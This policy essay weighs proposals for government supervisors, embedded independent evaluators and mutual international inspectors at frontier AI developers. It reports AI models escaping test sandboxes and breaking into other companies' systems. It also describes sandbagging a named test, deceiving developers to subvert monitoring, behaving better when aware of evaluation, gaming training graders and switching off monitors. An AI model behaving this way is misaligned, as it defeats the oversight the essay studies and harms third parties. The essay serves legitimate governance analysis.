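# Resident Inspectors Inside Frontier AI Companies: The Proposals and How They Could Fail

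## What a resident inspector is and what outside scrutiny AI developers face now

A resident inspector is someone an outside body appoints to work continuously at one company's site and oversee it. The familiar example is nuclear power in the United States, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, keeps inspectors with their own offices at the plants. Several proposals would create similar posts at frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The idea is practicable partly because there are only a handful of these companies.

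Some proposals would have officials supervise AI companies the way bank regulators supervise banks. These officials could demand any relevant information from a company and use discretion about what to pursue and how to respond. Other proposals rely on embedded evaluators, who belong to independent, non-government organisations and are given employee-like access by a developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes that access as comparable to what the company's own risk assessors or senior safety researchers have, including internal systems, documents and staff to question. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, carried out the first such placement in March 2026. It lasted three weeks, much shorter than the long-term presence that "resident" implies.

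### Neighbouring jobs

An auditor visits periodically, often once a year, compares the company's past conduct with a written standard, signs a report and leaves. The standard determines most of what the auditor looks at. A resident inspector follows events as they happen and decides from week to week what to examine more closely.

A pre-release tester measures what a model can do before the public gets it, usually through an API, a connection that lets outsiders send the model prompts and receive its answers. The tester may learn that the model is good at breaking into computers without learning which of the company's own systems it can reach, or whether anybody reads the alerts when it misbehaves.

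The company's safety team does know these things, or can find out. Its members are there every day and usually understand the models better than any outsider. But the executives whose plans they may have to oppose also set the team's budget and decide who gets promoted.

A resident inspector's daily routine most resembles that of a court-appointed monitor, an outsider who may spend years inside a company. A judge typically appoints a monitor after a company has broken the law or settled a case. The court's order defines the scope of the monitor's work, and the monitor leaves once the court is satisfied. A resident inspector, however, is posted without any finding of wrongdoing, and the post has no set end.

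### From finished models to internal deployment

Most outside evaluation of frontier AI has consisted of API tests shortly before release. This approach makes less sense now than it did when the danger seemed to begin with public access, because of internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before any public release. Charnock and colleagues list the uses as writing code, running experiments, and training, evaluating and monitoring other models. Models used in these ways operate on live systems with real permissions.

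The incidents of 2026 occurred in AI companies' testing programmes, which checks on released products do not cover. In July, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during an internal test and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which its models reached the internet during cybersecurity tests in misconfigured environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. News reports in August described a similar case at Meta.

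A developer could in principle build a copy of its internal set-up for evaluators working elsewhere, but Charnock and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. Outsiders would struggle to verify that the copy matches the original, which keeps changing as staff retrain models and give them new tools. Remote access also carries a security risk, since credentials sent over the internet can be stolen. The worst outcome is the theft of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever copies them has the model. Having evaluators work in a locked room on company-owned laptops reduces that risk.

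These arguments mainly support deep access, and only secondarily having evaluators work on site. The same paper concedes that embedded evaluators could work remotely, as some employees do. Being on site would give them more context, since they could attend meetings, ask quick follow-up questions, and compare what the company reports with what its staff actually do.

### Four choices that separate the proposals

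It matters who appoints and pays the inspector. A developer can invite an evaluator and settle the terms by contract, as happened in the 2026 placements. A government can send its own staff and bill the industry. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would begin with government examiners alone. If private verifiers later joined them, developers would pay their fees through a fund run by the regulator, and the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from any one developer would be capped. Delegation is the furthest from outside inspection, because the regulator lets a company's own employees carry out checks on the regulator's behalf. This practice is long established in aircraft certification.

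The proposals also differ on what the inspector may see. Charnock and colleagues sort access into infrastructure, personnel and documentation, and an inspector can have one without the others. An inspector who has every document but may not query a model depends on the tests the company chose to run. Under their scheme, the developer grants any request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and it must share that reason. A horizontal examination, which looks at one issue across several companies at once, requires someone to coordinate inspectors at different sites, however much access each inspector has at one firm.

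In most proposals, the inspector cannot order a company to do anything. The embedded evaluators proposed by Charnock and colleagues make recommendations and rely on escalation, which means passing a concern to someone with more power to act on it, such as a board or a government agency. ARI's plan includes emergency orders that could halt development, internal deployment or release, but senior federal officials issue them, and an order lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. The examiners in ARI's plan must report an imminent danger at once but cannot stop anything themselves.

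The proposals also differ on who reads the findings. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every quarter. The evaluator would control the text, and the developer could redact only narrowly defined sensitive material. Under ARI's plan, developers would file confidential quarterly reports with the government on how far AI has automated their research, and the public would get summaries of the safety portion and periodic aggregate reports. Publication lets outsiders press a company to respond, though a company can more easily hand over awkward details if they stay confidential.

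### What the law requires in December 2026

Three American states have passed laws requiring large frontier AI developers to publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk. The laws are the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the core of SB 53; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. A large frontier developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident in which a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

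| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Registration January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Reports on risk from internal use | Company's summary, normally every three months | Company's summary, normally every three months | Company's summary, normally every three months |
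| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Continuous presence on site | Not required | Not required | Not required |

California's incident deadline comes from a comparison on the legal news site JD Supra, and its penalty from the State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

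*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk management, and government bodies then verify their claims. This verification is limited so far. Companies write the summaries that the state receives, and may set their own reporting schedule if it is reasonable. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

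The most obvious place for a supervisor is New York's Department of Financial Services, which already examines banks and insurers. The final text of the state's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the department, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Developers will each pay a proportionate share of the office's costs. The office may consider additional requirements under the statute, but these concern reporting and publication and would be very hard to interpret as a power to station examiners at a company.

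Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, the Daily Herald reported. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The Illinois General Assembly's text provides for on-site work only as a security measure. A developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking.

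Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. ARI distinguishes compliance (whether a developer follows its framework) from adequacy (whether the framework is good enough). Illinois auditors will check only compliance, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework could pass.

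Two definitions in the New York and Illinois laws limit what developers must report. Both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer can use a new model internally for months without publishing the report required at release. Both also count the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to subvert monitoring counts even if no one is injured, but only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

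In the European Union, the AI Act imposes obligations on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, signatories themselves assess and reduce risks continuously throughout a model's life, including during development, and report their measures to the EU's AI Office. An appendix also requires independent external evaluators to conduct model evaluations. According to the entry on the Code in Kris Yotam's wiki, a company is exempt if it shows that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. These evaluators do the same job as pre-release testers and have no standing post at the company. Separately, the Commission has been able since August 2, 2026 to enforce the Act through requests for information,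 access to models and recalls, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. It can use those powers case by case without keeping anyone at a developer's offices.

### Five links

To prevent a harm, an inspector must see the relevant fact, understand what it means, stay independent enough to treat it as a problem, and be able to report it to someone with power, who must then act on it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these five conditions is met 80% of the time, independently of the others. All five would then be met about one time in three. Even a good argument for access, where most proposals are strongest, therefore leaves open most of the question of whether an inspector would prevent harm.

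Inspectors fail to see relevant facts because of evasion, which means steps a company takes, deliberately or out of habit, that keep those facts from them. Engineers who move an awkward conversation from the company chat to the car park are evading, whether or not they think of it that way. Inspectors can also fail to understand what they see, even with access to every record. For example, a log of an AI agent switching off a monitor may look like maintenance to someone who does not know the system.

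An inspector can lose independence in two ways. Material capture is leniency caused by money or career prospects, as when an examiner softens a finding because she hopes the company will hire her next year. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which former inspectors may not work for the companies they inspected. American law sets this at one year for certain senior bank examiners. Cultural capture is leniency that develops when inspectors come to share the outlook of the people they inspect. An inspector who has spent two years among engineers who shrug off false alarms may start to do the same, and a ban on later employment does not prevent that.

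Reporting is hard when the inspector's finding is a trade secret or describes a vulnerability that an attacker could use. The people who must act on the report may never have met the inspector, and they have a release date to meet. Their response also affects what the inspector learns later, because employees who see one warning ignored have little reason to bring the inspector another.

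## The case for government supervisors with legal powers

Embedded evaluators need a developer's permission to enter, and then depend on its managers to act on what they find. Officials with legal powers could demand information and act on it themselves. Peter Wills argued for such officials in a long 2025 article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, and summarised the argument for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

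Wills describes an arrangement in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* in which a legislature would ban some activity, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. A developer that accepts would regularly report on its activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors would follow up on concerns by asking for more documents, interviewing employees at any level or sitting in on internal meetings, without first having to open a formal investigation.

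Supervisors would largely decide for themselves what to do next. Early on, they might give informal advice or pass a good safety practice from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a deployment, require changes to the system or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence. The 2025 article also lists powers to prohibit or undo a deployment. Wills expects companies to cooperate, partly because those that are candid can receive lighter oversight.

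This is an unusual way to regulate. Lev Menand points out in *Why Supervise Banks?* (2021) that most American agencies work at arm's length and enforce broad statutory principles through formal legal proceedings. Federal oversight of AI developers is weaker still. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary framework for companies to share models with federal evaluators, according to the Hoover Institution.

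Supervisors would have the clearest advantage over existing law when companies deploy models internally, which triggers no release report in New York or Illinois. In the first week of a new model's internal use, a supervisor could ask which systems it can access and who monitors it. Wills wants supervisors to learn of unannounced jumps in capability and to monitor how developers use AI tools in their own work.

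### When discretion is worth the risk

Officials who can decide what to investigate and whom to delay can abuse that freedom. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* therefore argues that governments should use supervision only if no other approach to regulation can achieve the goal, supervision could achieve it, and the goal matters more than the dangers of giving public servants discretion. Wills concludes that supervising frontier AI developers meets all three conditions.

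The argument that no other approach will work is based on uncertainty. Detailed rules written today would soon be out of date. Many of the gravest risks are still speculative, so strict rules might block useful products for no benefit. Ordinary liability deals poorly with society-wide harms. Supervision lets a government gather information and build expertise now, then tighten its demands if the evidence warrants it.

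This is a strong argument against writing a long rulebook, but government supervisors are not the only alternative. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers who opt in. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The scheme would not cover developers that decline to join, a gap that the ban in Wills's scheme would close.

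A compulsory industry self-regulator is a closer rival to government supervisors. The model is FINRA, a private body that oversees American securities brokers under a federal agency. AI companies and lawmakers have backed the idea of a FINRA for AI, according to the Cato Institute. Such a body could demand the same documents as a government supervisor and might more easily match industry pay for engineers. It would also write and enforce the rules, so the make-up of its board may be the most consequential design choice, according to Lawfare, a law and security publication. Anyone who doubts that an industry with seats on the board can restrain itself has a reason to prefer government supervisors.

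Wills concedes that supervisors may become too deferential to companies that can pay far more than the state, or so zealous that they block good products. He also concedes that companies may not know how to comply when so much depends on judgement, and that hackers would have a new target. Politicians may keep adding to the supervisors' duties until the worst risks get little attention. He thinks careful design and hiring can keep these problems manageable.

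Arbitrary use of power looks like the hardest risk to prevent through design. An official who can delay a dangerous model without waiting for a new rule can also delay a harmless one because its developer has fallen out with the White House. Lawfare argues that without truly independent agencies, an AI supervisor's approach will follow the party in power, whichever part of government houses the supervisor. Requiring written reasons and letting courts review decisions would help, but both would also slow the supervisor down.

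### Constant attention to one company

Some supporters want a more intensive version, which they call dedicated continuous supervision. "Continuous" refers to how often the regulator receives information. Large American banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and supervisory staff spend most of their time reading them. Supervisors also meet regularly with people from the board down to individual business lines, and can ask how a manager became comfortable with a decision. Occasionally, they examine a single subject in depth.

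"Dedicated" means the same people concentrate on the same company. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, assigned 15–20 staff exclusively to each of the eight largest and most important bank holding companies. A dedicated team learns how its bank differs from the others and whom to call about a problem. Both sides also know they will be dealing with each other next year, which gives them a reason to behave well.

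Bank supervisors mostly examine how a bank manages its risks and leave the managing to the bank. They check the underlying data when a question is especially important or they suspect the bank's account is misleading. A supervisor using this approach at an AI company would start with the company's risk management process. If a safety test gave a surprisingly reassuring result, the supervisor might try to reproduce that result.

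The supervisor would want whatever evidence the company's own safety team relies on, or should rely on. That includes logs of model outputs, the reasoning that models write before they answer, and versions of models trained without the usual refusals, which testers use to find out what a model could do if misused. Supporters see little need for routine access to training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. But the supervisor may need that access, since a change in how a company trains its models can change how they behave.

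Supervisors could do all of this without being based at the company. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, tends to place staff permanently at large banks, while British regulators tend not to. Supporters of continuous supervision expect AI to resemble banking, where records can be sent to the supervisor, rather than nuclear power, where inspectors have equipment such as pumps and valves to look at. The exception is deep examinations of a model's internals, which they say supervisors should carry out at the developer's offices to avoid creating a second copy of the weights.

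Remote supervisors would miss the corridor conversations and quick follow-up questions that Charnock and colleagues value in on-site work. But the case for government supervisors depends mostly on their legal right to information, which a government could grant without placing them inside the companies.

Some people who are otherwise wary of heavy regulation support the focus on companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Such a law can apply while a company is training a model or using it internally, when there may be no product to regulate.

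### Do AI companies meet the conditions?

Banking and nuclear power have dedicated continuous supervision, while most industries do not. Its supporters attribute this to three features that make it desirable and two that make it affordable, and argue that AI companies have all five.

One reason to use supervisors is that companies may be tempted to game the rules. The more predictable a required report is, the more easily a company can satisfy it while ignoring its purpose. Suppose a rule requires a developer to run one named test of a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens. The developer could train the model to do badly on that kind of question while leaving the rest of its knowledge intact. It is harder to prepare for a supervisor who can choose a different test each time. Supporters admit that they don't know which features of an industry make gaming a serious problem, and they mostly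 infer the danger in AI from the money at stake. That inference is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than the long record of financial firms gaming their regulators.

Complexity is a stronger argument for supervisors. Big banks are so complicated that a regulator needs several people on each one just to keep up. Using those people only for a few scheduled examinations a year would be wasteful, so supervision tends to become continuous. AI companies are also large, and even their own researchers understand the technology poorly in many respects. But it would be hard to find people who could do the job. The Cato Institute describes existing government institutions as poorly equipped to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Wills replies that a government that can't match industry salaries can still offer talented people the chance to serve the public and make real decisions. Some will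 accept that offer, but an agency would need many of them.

The argument from speed is that danger is not always concentrated at a product's launch. When it is, regulators can examine the product closely and then mostly leave it alone. But banks can collapse at any time, and reactors have had accidents in routine operation. In AI, the most serious risks may come before release, during internal deployment. Models that a developer uses for its own research could tamper with the training of their successors or copy themselves outside the company, and someone could steal them before the public knows they exist.

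The 2026 incidents inside the companies' testing programmes fit this account well. An auditor who visits once a year, as Illinois will require, would probably have learned of them long afterwards. A supervisor on site might have noticed the badly configured test environments beforehand. But once a model has started breaking into another company's computers, even an on-site supervisor may be too late to stop it.

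Most industries have no resident supervisors because of the expense, so supporters add the condition that accidents must be able to do great damage. They assume that AI accidents could do at least roughly as much damage as those in finance and nuclear power, and anyone who thinks the dangers are overblown will reject that assumption. Preventing relatively small losses would be enough to justify the salaries alone. Teams the size of the Federal Reserve's at six companies would total at most 120 people. At an assumed $500,000 per person, they would cost $60 million a year, or $10 million per company. That is 2% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold in the state laws, and much less for the largest developers. Delays to useful products could cost far more, and those costs are harder to estimate.

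The number of companies also has to be small. Supporters count 54 nuclear power plants in the United States, eight bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve's fullest supervision and between three and six American companies at the AI frontier. Ball, who prefers private governance, agrees that the small number of frontier developers makes the field easier to govern by law. The number may grow, because capabilities that are expensive to develop usually become cheaper to reproduce. A government could then fully supervise the companies at the frontier and supervise the others less, but a model that was at the frontier two years ago may still be dangerous.

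### What banks and reactors have that AI lacks

AI's similarities to banking and nuclear power do not prove that the same kind of supervision will work. Those industries may have supervisors for political reasons, such as public fear after an accident. Supervisors also sometimes fail, and both Congress and the banking industry put much of the blame for the American bank failures of 2023 on them. The choice of comparison also matters. Victor Frimpong, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frimpong on Supervising Artificial Intelligence* (2026), looks for lessons in Swiss anti-money-laundering supervision, European data protection and Indian securities self-regulation, among others. Wills himself cites aviation, food and drugs, and environmental protection, where regulators also know less than the companies they oversee.

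A more specific objection is that nobody has an agreed measure of the chance that an AI model will deceive its developer or help someone build a weapon. Banks, by contrast, use Value at Risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with some small probability over a given period. If a bank's one-day Value at Risk at 99% is $10 million, it expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. Nuclear engineers use core damage frequency, the estimated rate of accidents that damage a reactor's core. A frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year means one such accident is expected in 10,000 years of running the reactor. Experts argue about how to calculate both numbers, but a supervisor can ask for them and tell when they get worse.

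Supporters of supervision think this gap helps their case. A fixed rule must specify what to measure and set a threshold, and if legislators choose badly, companies may spend years meeting a standard that has little to do with safety. A supervisor can start from a broad duty to keep risk low, ask the company to justify its approach, and demand different evidence when researchers find a better test. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) similarly favour starting with high-level principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure. Regulators would closely monitor how developers comply, and would probably move towards specific rules as understanding improves.

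The history of banking gives this some support. Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026) compared banks with AI in a Wall Street Journal opinion piece in May, and Peter Conti-Brown also co-wrote a history of American bank supervision with Sean Vanatta. According to a review in American Affairs, a policy journal, that history shows that supervision is powerful and malleable, and often good for the health of banks. The reviewer adds that people who now defend supervision may come to regret it, since the flexibility that helps supervisors respond to new risks also makes it easy for new political leaders to redirect them.

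Without agreed measures, fixed rules would probably do badly, but supervisors might too. A bank examiner who wants to stop something can point to a number that the bank's own managers accept. An AI supervisor who wants to delay a release may have only a suspicion and some ambiguous test results, while the company's engineers, who know the model better, say it is fine. So of Wills's three conditions, the least certain is that supervision could achieve its goal.

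Juneja and Sane (2026), in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, make a related point about banks' use of AI. Supervisors used to be able to inspect what they regulated. A bank's lending scorecard was a short list of factors with fixed weights, and an examiner could trace each factor to a document and ask why the bank used it. A bank that rents an AI model has no such list to show. A frontier developer owns its model and has the training records, so a supervisor there could examine much more than a bank examiner can. But even the developer has no stated reason for each of the model's billions of numerical weights.

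Critics of bank supervision before the 2008 crisis said that examiners watched individual banks and missed the risks that ran between them. Regulators responded with stress tests, which estimate how banks would fare in the same imagined crisis, and with more horizontal examinations. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) adapts this approach to risks that build up inside several AI developers at once. If the developers all used the same flawed method to monitor their agents, for example, each might look normal to its own supervisors because the others looked the same.

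*Who Can Say No?* (2026) goes further and finds that every borrowed model of oversight fails somewhere. Existing mechanisms were made for slower technologies and for harms that people could describe in advance and mostly undo. An AI deployment, for example, cannot always be undone, because a developer can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall weights that others have copied. The bank supervisor model fails at national borders, according to the paper, because an American official who can halt a training run in California has no authority over one in China.

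### Whole-Lab Inspection

One proposal would have American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's frontier AI companies. On July 28, 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called on the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. Sceptics reply that the United States could not tell whether China was keeping its side of a slowdown. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes the mutual inspections as a solution and calls them Whole-Lab Inspection.

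The inspectors would have read-only access to nearly everything, including company messages, work logs, code repositories and data on how the company uses its computing power. Companies already collect much of this data. They log the jobs that researchers submit and, according to AI Frontiers, most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use AI agents to search the material for possible violations. They would also work alongside staff in offices and data centres, where they could question employees and examine hardware by hand.

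To enforce a limit on AI systems that improve AI, inspectors would start with the jobs using the most computing power and check whether they are for research into new capabilities. They could also check how long agents work without a human and whether any AI system can start a training run by itself. Another possible limit is on post-training, the later stage in which developers improve a model's skills in areas such as coding. To enforce this limit, inspectors would compare the model's abilities before and after post-training and look at what the training data was meant to teach.

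The usual plans for checking such a deal need technology that is not ready, because they try to verify what chips are doing without revealing anything else. A determined government might defeat them by extracting secret keys from the hardware or using lasers to flip individual bits. Whole-Lab Inspection avoids this problem by giving up on secrecy. Inspectors can read the logs and question the engineer who started a job, so they do not need tamper-proof chips to find out what the job is doing.

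The case then depends on whether governments would accept losing trade secrets. AI Frontiers argues that they would lose little, because researchers change employers, publish their work and post breakthroughs on company chat, and spies can bribe staff or hack in. This is the least convincing step in the argument, because an inspector with access to every code repository could get nearly all the secrets at once, while a rival that steals them gets only some, late, and cannot be sure they are complete. The country that is ahead would also give up more than it received.

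Inspectors inside known companies would also miss a project hidden somewhere else. The proposed answer is to count chips. Only a few firms make the most advanced ones, so governments could compare the chipmakers' production and sales records with the computing power that known projects declare, then check satellite images and electricity use for large undeclared data centres. If either country refused inspection, the other could still slow its AI development through export controls or sabotage, but this would bring the two countries closer to the kind of conflict that a slowdown is supposed to prevent.

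The commentary cites arms control as a precedent. For more than two decades, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's military bases and counted warheads by hand, even during the collapse of the Soviet Union. This is good evidence that rivals can accept intrusive visits when both fear the alternative. A commentary in Fortune (2026) nevertheless argues that nuclear arms control is the wrong model for AI and that finance is a better one. The tasks do differ, because a treaty can set a number of warheads but there is no comparable unit for "autonomous AI research". An inspector would have to judge whether a particular experiment counted as such research.

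Foreign inspectors would at least be unlikely to go easy on a company in the hope of a job there, but their governments might press them to collect secrets or to report violations that had not happened. Disputes over the purpose of a training run would also be harder to settle than disputes over the number of warheads. Warheads can often be recounted, but the two governments would have to decide whose engineers to believe about a training run.

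## The case for independent evaluators with employee-like access

Supporters of embedded evaluators agree with Wills that the worst dangers may arise inside AI companies, where officials see little, but they would send in independent organisations that already do similar work, such as METR, instead of government supervisors. A government that wants its own supervisors inside the companies must find people who understand the models, pay them enough to stay, and protect them from the next change of administration. Using independent organisations would avoid much of this.

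The evaluators would investigate incidents and tell the government what had happened and what the company should change. Between incidents, a few of them would stay at each company to follow the internal chat, look through logs, sit in the cafeteria and ask executives for interviews. They need to be there early because a company may make its most dangerous decision when it sets up a training run, long before it has a product to test.

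Supporters also worry about how governments respond to an incident when they have no investigators to send. Lawmakers who write to the company get the company's own account. Officials who distrust that account might put export controls on a model, call in the National Security Agency (NSA), or demand information under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president broad powers over private industry. A credible investigation would be a more useful option.

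### Why not send officials?

Supporters give four reasons for preferring independent evaluators, and the most practical is expertise. The American government has some able testers at the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But supporters think the government has too few people for this job, and that the department's politics hold the center back. Independent organisations already do the work and can hire faster.

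That is a fair description of 2026, but the outside organisations are small too. Supporters think METR is the closest to being able to do the whole job, with Apollo Research some way behind. They want more such groups so that the government does not depend on one. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators may have to move staff from pre-release testing and research to fill the new posts.

Supporters also want to keep evaluators out of fights between agencies. The White House, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department could each end up in charge of AI policy. An agency might spend two years building a team of inspectors, then refuse to hand it over if another agency is put in charge. An outside organisation can work for whichever agency gets the job. This argument would be much weaker once Congress chose one.

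Rapport with staff may matter for longer. Evaluators know many of the safety researchers at AI companies, speak their jargon and can tell when a remark is a joke. Supporters expect employees would go quiet in a chat channel if a team from the NSA joined it. Charnock and colleagues likewise think employees may tell on-site reviewers things in conversation that they have not raised with management. So an official with a legal right to every document could learn less than an evaluator whom employees will talk to.

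Finally, supporters think it would be too intrusive for the state to embed its own people in companies, as China's Communist Party does. They do not want American political officials involved in the daily business of private firms. An independent evaluator could gather information and answer the government's questions, but the government would have to decide separately whether to take any further action.

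How much protection this gives depends on who instructs the evaluators. Supporters would prefer a law but doubt that Congress will pass one in time. Without one, they want the White House to tell companies informally that it wants evaluators let in, phoning chief executives if necessary. Companies would probably comply because none wants a quarrel with the administration. But employees may see little difference between an official and an evaluator who got in because the White House called. The party in power would also decide which companies got the calls, and Lawfare raised the same worry about government supervisors.

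Supporters concede that evaluators could be captured. The familiarity that gets engineers talking also makes an evaluator less inclined to challenge them. Supporters think this problem is worst while companies can choose whether to admit evaluators, and they expect evaluators to become tougher once a government mandate secures their place. A mandate would reduce material capture, since a company could no longer end the arrangement over an unwelcome report, but it would do much less about cultural capture. Rotating staff and using several organisations would help, but supporters call this an open problem and conclude that the government will need some of its own experts to oversee the evaluators.

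That concession weakens the argument from expertise, which is based on the government's shortage of experts. The argument still has some force, because checking an evaluator's work should take fewer people than doing the work.

### Too late at the final checkpoint

Until recently, outside testers usually worked on a model's final checkpoint, the version saved at the end of training. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, or covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that final-checkpoint tests could not have caught problems like the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

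One argument for employee-like access is that a model can do harm during internal deployment, long before release. Another is that a tester who has only the model cannot examine the company's monitoring and procedures.

Apollo's last point is about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that notices a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's earlier research with OpenAI showed that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave. An evaluator who can read records of a model's ordinary work inside the company relies less on staged tests.

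The same research with OpenAI gives a more specific reason to watch training. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding some answers over others, often with an automatic grader. The two organisations found that as this training progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for. An evaluator with access to the intermediate checkpoints could see when this shift began and ask what had changed around then. A tester who receives only the final version may find the shift but has no way to trace it, and may not find it at all if the model has also learned to do well on tests.

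Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator and has since become one. Its central claim is still consistent with the evidence, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test. But a company could address much of the timing problem by sending outside evaluators earlier checkpoints, without embedding them. That would not address how staff use and monitor the model.

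### The same access as the company's own assessors

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at or with the Centre for the Governance of AI, make the fuller case for placing evaluators inside companies. They cite the security and realism of using the developer's own systems, and they expect on-site evaluators to pursue surprising results more easily, find weaknesses before these cause incidents, and speed up the investigation of incidents that still happen. METR's short pilot at Anthropic in March supports the claim about weaknesses, since METR found several previously unknown ones in the company's monitoring.

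Prevention could also save developers money. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident "temporarily slowed model development" and caused great cost and delays to its research. An evaluator who already works at the company could start investigating an incident sooner, because they know its systems, have the necessary accounts and have signed the legal agreements. An investigator who arrives afterward has to arrange all of this while the evidence is fresh and the engineers are busy.

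The paper's main recommendation on access is that evaluators get the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior safety researchers. This standard is more useful than a list of documents, which would soon be out of date at a company that keeps changing its tools. Evaluators could open any new log that the company's risk assessors can open.

A weakness of parity is that an evaluator with the same access as the company's safety team will not see anything executives keep from that team. The paper would require a developer to grant further requests or explain its refusal, but this helps only if the evaluator knows enough to ask.

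At a minimum, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to examine three subjects related to a company's internal use of AI:

- **Monitoring.** Do the company's monitors cover the agent activity that matters, do they reliably flag harmful behaviour, and does anyone review the flags?
- **Permissions and security controls.** What does the company prevent its agents from doing, and can they get around the restrictions?
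- **Alignment.** Do models pursue the goals their developers intend at every stage of their development, without deceiving people or cheating on their tasks, and will current methods of ensuring this still work on more capable models?

The other main recommendation is that evaluators be present continuously. A company's systems change so often that a finding from March may be wrong by June. An evaluator who stays can also check whether a fix still works months later. Where a permanent placement is not yet possible, the proposal allows repeated visits, with extra ones after serious incidents, but only as a temporary measure.

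Companies have reason to hesitate, because evaluators might overhear trade secrets unrelated to their work. The paper suggests giving evaluators access only to relevant systems, logging what they do, and requiring a cooling-off period before they can join a competitor. Under strict enough rules, an evaluator could be less likely than an employee to take secrets to a competitor, since the employee may be able to move there without waiting.

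Legal exposure is harder to remove. If an evaluator writes down evidence of wrongdoing, a court may demand the document. An American federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a breach of its systems. One suggested remedy is an exit clause, which would let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the findings come out. That would defeat much of the purpose of the evaluation, because a developer would be most tempted to withdraw when the findings were bad.

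As long as embedding is voluntary, a company can avoid these risks by refusing to admit evaluators. Charnock and colleagues worry that the risks will discourage developers from taking part or granting deep access.

### Amodei's promise and his proposed law

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026). He worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. The Hugging Face incident also alarmed him, and he feared that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

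His plan has three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, then companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally governments would seek a global arrangement. Evaluators come first because they make it possible to verify the later commitments. A company that slows down needs some assurance, beyond its rivals' public statements, that they are slowing down too.

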